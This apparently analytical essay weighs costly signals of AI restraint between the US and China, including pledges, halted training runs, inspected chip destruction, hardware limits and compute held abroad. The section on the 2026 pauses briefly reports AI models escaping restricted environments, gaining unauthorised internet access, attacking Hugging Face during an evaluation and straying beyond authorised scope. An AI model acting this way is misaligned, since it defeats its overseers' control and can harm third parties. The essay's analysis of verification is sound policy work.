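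Eighty-nine days is longer than Moscow needed to bring stored tanks back to the front, and might be long enough for a rival to react. IAPS thinks that if AI advanced over months or years, China would probably have time to notice and respond to American progress, although a sudden breakthrough could surprise it. But the rival would have to recognise that something was wrong. Most American agencies did not expect the Soviet ground forces to grow again before 2000, so returning tanks would have been an obvious warning. A state that cut its compute once could return to its old level within three months without breaking its word, and the new chips would look routine. To last as the Soviet cuts did, an AI gesture would also have to limit how much compute the state could add afterwards.

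## Possible AI gestures, one by one

CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023), an early attempt to apply costly signals to AI, gives examples of each of Quek's four kinds of cost. A government can tie its hands with policy statements, votes in international bodies or public promises to test its models. It can sink costs into licensing schemes and test facilities, or keep paying to account for the AI chips in its data centres. It can also pay now for interpretable models and recover the expense later.

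CSET was concerned with many kinds of misunderstanding, including those that arise when companies release language models. Most of its examples would do little to reassure a rival that feared attack. A hostile government would also want AI it had tested and could understand, since an unreliable weapon is dangerous to its owner. Chip accounting is the most useful item on the list, because it could help outsiders learn how much compute a state has and where.

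### A public pledge

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty. The vow would be public, but nobody could confirm that Washington would keep it. Breaking it would mostly damage the country's reputation, which they think is probably too small a penalty. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, especially if the country gained from it, and other governments would have little leverage over a state that already dominated them.

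Congress could pass a law requiring the president to consult it before using force against another state, which would be harder to take back than a speech. It could also require the Pentagon to tell more than a handful of people on the oversight committees about its most secret AI-derived weapons. The wording would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. A first strike that AI systems carried out in an afternoon might meet neither condition. Patell and Guest also warn that new rules for AI weapons could alarm a rival by suggesting that such weapons were coming.

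Another option is to write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave. Beijing could read a published specification but could not tell whether the American military used a model trained to follow it. The developer could also rewrite the document in a day.

### A halted training run

A company or government that stops a training run loses time but keeps the chips, the data and usually a saved copy of the half-trained model, so it can restart within hours. A rival might notice a fall in the data centre's power use, but the operator could keep the chips busy with other work or continue the run elsewhere. Inspectors could confirm that the run had stopped, but only while they were in the building.

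A hostile government might halt a training run to repair a fault or wait for better chips, so a short halt reveals little about its aims. A halt reveals more the longer it is relative to the state's lead. A state that is six months ahead can stop for two weeks and give up almost no strategic advantage. If it stops for six months, it may lose its lead, which a government that hoped to dominate its rivals would be very reluctant to risk.

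### A cluster dismantled under inspection

Destroying chips is the closest AI equivalent to melting down tanks. Inspectors could record the chips' serial numbers and watch workers destroy them. They would know that those chips were gone, but not whether others were stored elsewhere.

A state that gave up one-fifth of its chips could buy replacements, and at recent growth rates it would make up the cut in about three months. Recovery would take longer if the state also gave up the site's power supply and cooling, because it would then have to replace those too.

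Inspectors could also check that the state was not just scrapping old chips it was about to replace. The gesture would be most convincing if the state destroyed new chips at a site well suited to automated AI research and accepted a ceiling on later purchases. But the state would then need enough compute elsewhere to defend itself.

### Data centres open to foreign inspectors

A state that lets a rival's inspectors into its data centres keeps all its compute, but secret preparations at those sites become harder. It could expel the inspectors in a day, though that would be an obvious warning, much clearer than a delivery of new chips. The rival would still have to act on the warning before the state gained much from the absence of inspectors.

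A hostile government could open its civilian data centres to inspectors and do its military work at a site it had not declared. How useful inspection is therefore depends on how well the rival can search for undeclared sites.

Inspectors might also learn how to build more capable models, or where a cyberattack would do the most damage. CSET notes the tension between openness and security. This risk makes the gesture harder to make, but it would worry a peaceful state about as much as a hostile one, so it adds little to the gesture's value as evidence of peaceful intent.

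### Chips with built-in limits

*Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, describes a proposed extra processor attached to each AI chip (Aarne and Petrie, 2025). The processor could let outsiders verify claims about what the chip had done or would do. It could also enforce agreed rules on the chip's use, for example on how developers train dangerous models.

A rival would first have to trust the design. Some people suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and flaws in a chip's physical defences might be even harder to spot. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build one of the two processors in a device, which would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Each bloc could also build the tamper-proof casing for the other's chips, since it would want that casing to be strong.

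Inspectors would watch the factories and test a random sample of finished chips. If they tested one chip in a thousand and always recognised a doctored one, their chance of catching a state that slipped *n* doctored chips into production would be

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

For 1,000 chips, Aarne and Petrie put this at 63 percent. The same formula gives over 99 percent for 5,000 chips and only 0.1 percent for a single chip. Sampling would therefore be a good defence against a large secret cluster but a poor one against the theft of a powerful model from the system, which might require only one compromised device.

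A state could also stockpile ordinary chips or secretly make new ones without the extra processor. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie want a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, and they expect intelligence agencies to search for violations. A hostile state with a large hidden stock could readily accept flexHEGs on all its other chips. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might still need several years of development.

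Patell and Guest also discuss active shields, weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. Existing locks on nuclear weapons prevent anyone from firing them without authorisation, but they do not restrain the military as a whole. If active shields worked, they would give a rival an assurance against attack that the West never got from Gorbachev's "clearly defensive" divisions, which could still have advanced.

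### Compute under joint control

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and still use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise of restraint, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest call this an escrow, after the arrangement in which a third party holds assets for two others.

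Placing chips with a third-party host has an advantage over scrapping them. A peaceful state would keep most of the civilian benefits, while a hostile one would expect to lose the chips when it attacked. That gives a peaceful state more reason than a hostile one to accept, as Kydd's argument requires. But a government that expected to gain enormous power from an attack might consider the chips a small loss. It might also try to recover them by force. The host could destroy them at the first sign of aggression, so the attacker would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

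The escrow would also lose its force if the state kept building at home. If 20 percent of its compute is abroad and the rest grows 2.5 times a year, the share abroad after one year is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 2.5) ≈ 9 percent.

After two years it is about 4 percent. The state would have to keep adding chips to the escrow, and both governments would have to agree on a host. China might doubt that an American ally would ever seize the chips, and the United States might fear that a friend of China would seize them without cause. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such a loss of sovereignty today.

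| Gesture | What the sender gives up | Who could check it | How fast it could be undone | Why a hostile state might do it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Some reputation, if it breaks its word | Nobody, until the state breaks it | At once; longer for a law | It costs little |
| Halted training run | Time | Inspectors on site; weak clues from outside | Hours | It has a fault to fix or another site |
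| Cluster dismantled under inspection | Chips | Inspectors, for that site | About three months for a fifth of all compute | It was about to replace the chips |
| Data centres open to inspectors | Secrecy | Inspectors, for declared sites | A day, but visibly | It has an undeclared site |
| Chips with built-in limits | Some freedom to use its chips | Any state that trusts the design and the factory checks | Depends on its stock of ordinary chips | It has enough hidden chips |
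| Compute held abroad | Secure possession of its chips | The host country | As long as seizing or replacing the chips takes | It expects to gain more than the chips are worth |

### The American pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October.

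A foreign government would have struggled to confirm any of this. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), so anyone relying on its public statements could have believed for another three weeks that the pause was still in force. Even reviewers OpenAI had let in could not confirm everything. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had found several vulnerabilities in its internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

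The pause also did not limit OpenAI's hardware. If a company's compute grows by a factor of 2.5 each year and deliveries continue as usual, it has about 3 percent more compute after 11 days.

There were other pauses that summer. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had suspended part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Anthropic wrote the same month that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks while it improved its security and alignment work. Both companies were trying to control their own systems, and Beijing had no way to inspect either pause.

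OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Outsiders can see that a company has not released a model, but not whether it uses the model internally. A rival that fears a secret American advantage may find an unreleased model more worrying than one it can test.

On 29 September President Donald Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. According to the Associated Press, it commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures would help a company police itself, but they would not let a foreign government see how much compute the company had or what it was training.

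### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade talks, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced further talks and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next meeting was due by November. The announcement set no date for opening the channel. It also did not specify which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would have to disclose, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes.

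Such a channel could help in a crisis. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how either government would convince the other that an intrusion by runaway AI agents was not a deliberate attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other.

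But the channel would not remove anything a rival fears. Even a hostile government would want to avoid an accidental war, and it could use the channel to pass off an attack as an accident. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, describes dialogue as a possible confidence-building measure, which fairly describes what the two governments agreed to.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement is therefore a pledge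 in its weakest form, known mainly from one side's account.

The presidents' meeting was separate from the formal AI dialogue. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as forthcoming. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. That would make both countries' models safer, but neither government would learn much about the other's aims.

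### How the American steps looked from China

Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account affiliated with Chinese state television, published a list of what the November dialogue should settle. The list, reprinted in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, called for shared definitions of serious risk, rules for reporting models that escape control, and a larger role for China and other countries. It did not mention the American pauses, which is unsurprising. The companies had paused because their systems were misbehaving, so a Chinese official could easily have taken the pauses as evidence that American AI was becoming more dangerous rather than as a concession.

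US chip policy gave Beijing a much clearer signal. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Two Chinese ministries objected. He Weiwen, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), said the United States needed to take concrete steps to undo the harm.

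In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent defends the American position on security grounds, arguing that a technological lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This is another case of the security dilemma, because the chip restrictions the United States uses to protect itself make China less able to defend itself against whatever American companies build. An American gesture of restraint would have to overcome the effect of those restrictions to reassure Beijing.

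### Could several partial gestures add up?

There is a strong case that no gesture available today qualifies. States could make a pledge or halt a training run immediately, but they could reverse either just as quickly. Dismantling a cluster would last longer, but the rival would not know how many chips remained or how soon new ones would arrive. FlexHEGs and compute held abroad might deal with some of these problems, but FlexHEGs need more development, and governments are unlikely to agree to hold compute abroad. Trump has said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

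Chan's doubts do not rule out a unilateral gesture, because it needs no treaty. Patell and Guest also argue that several measures together might reassure a rival even if each would fail alone. How much reassurance the measures would have to provide depends on what the rival already believes.

The imaginary government that weighed preventive war against being trampled starts with a 50 percent estimate of the chance of misuse. If it is certain that its rival will gain a decisive advantage, gestures have to lower that estimate to below 10 percent, which takes a combined likelihood ratio above 9. If it is unsure about the advantage, an estimate below 40 percent is enough, which takes a ratio above 1.5. If each gesture provides new evidence and has a ratio of 1.25, two are enough to exceed 1.5 (1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.56), but exceeding 9 takes ten.

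The choice of gestures therefore matters as much as the number. Inspectors who watch a state destroy a cluster cannot rule out a hidden stockpile of chips, but records from chip factories could help them look for one. A ceiling on chip purchases would stop the state from quickly replacing what it destroyed. A hostile government that wanted to keep its computing capacity would have to evade all three measures, and each attempt would give its rival another chance to catch it.

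The American steps of 2026 did not combine in this way. A hostile government could have paused unsafe training, signed a voluntary accord and opened an incident channel almost as readily as a peaceful one. Each step therefore had a likelihood ratio close to one, and the product of several such ratios is still close to one. A state that wanted to send a stronger signal could begin by letting its rival count the chips at a few large data centres. This requires no new technology and would give both sides a baseline for measuring any later cut.
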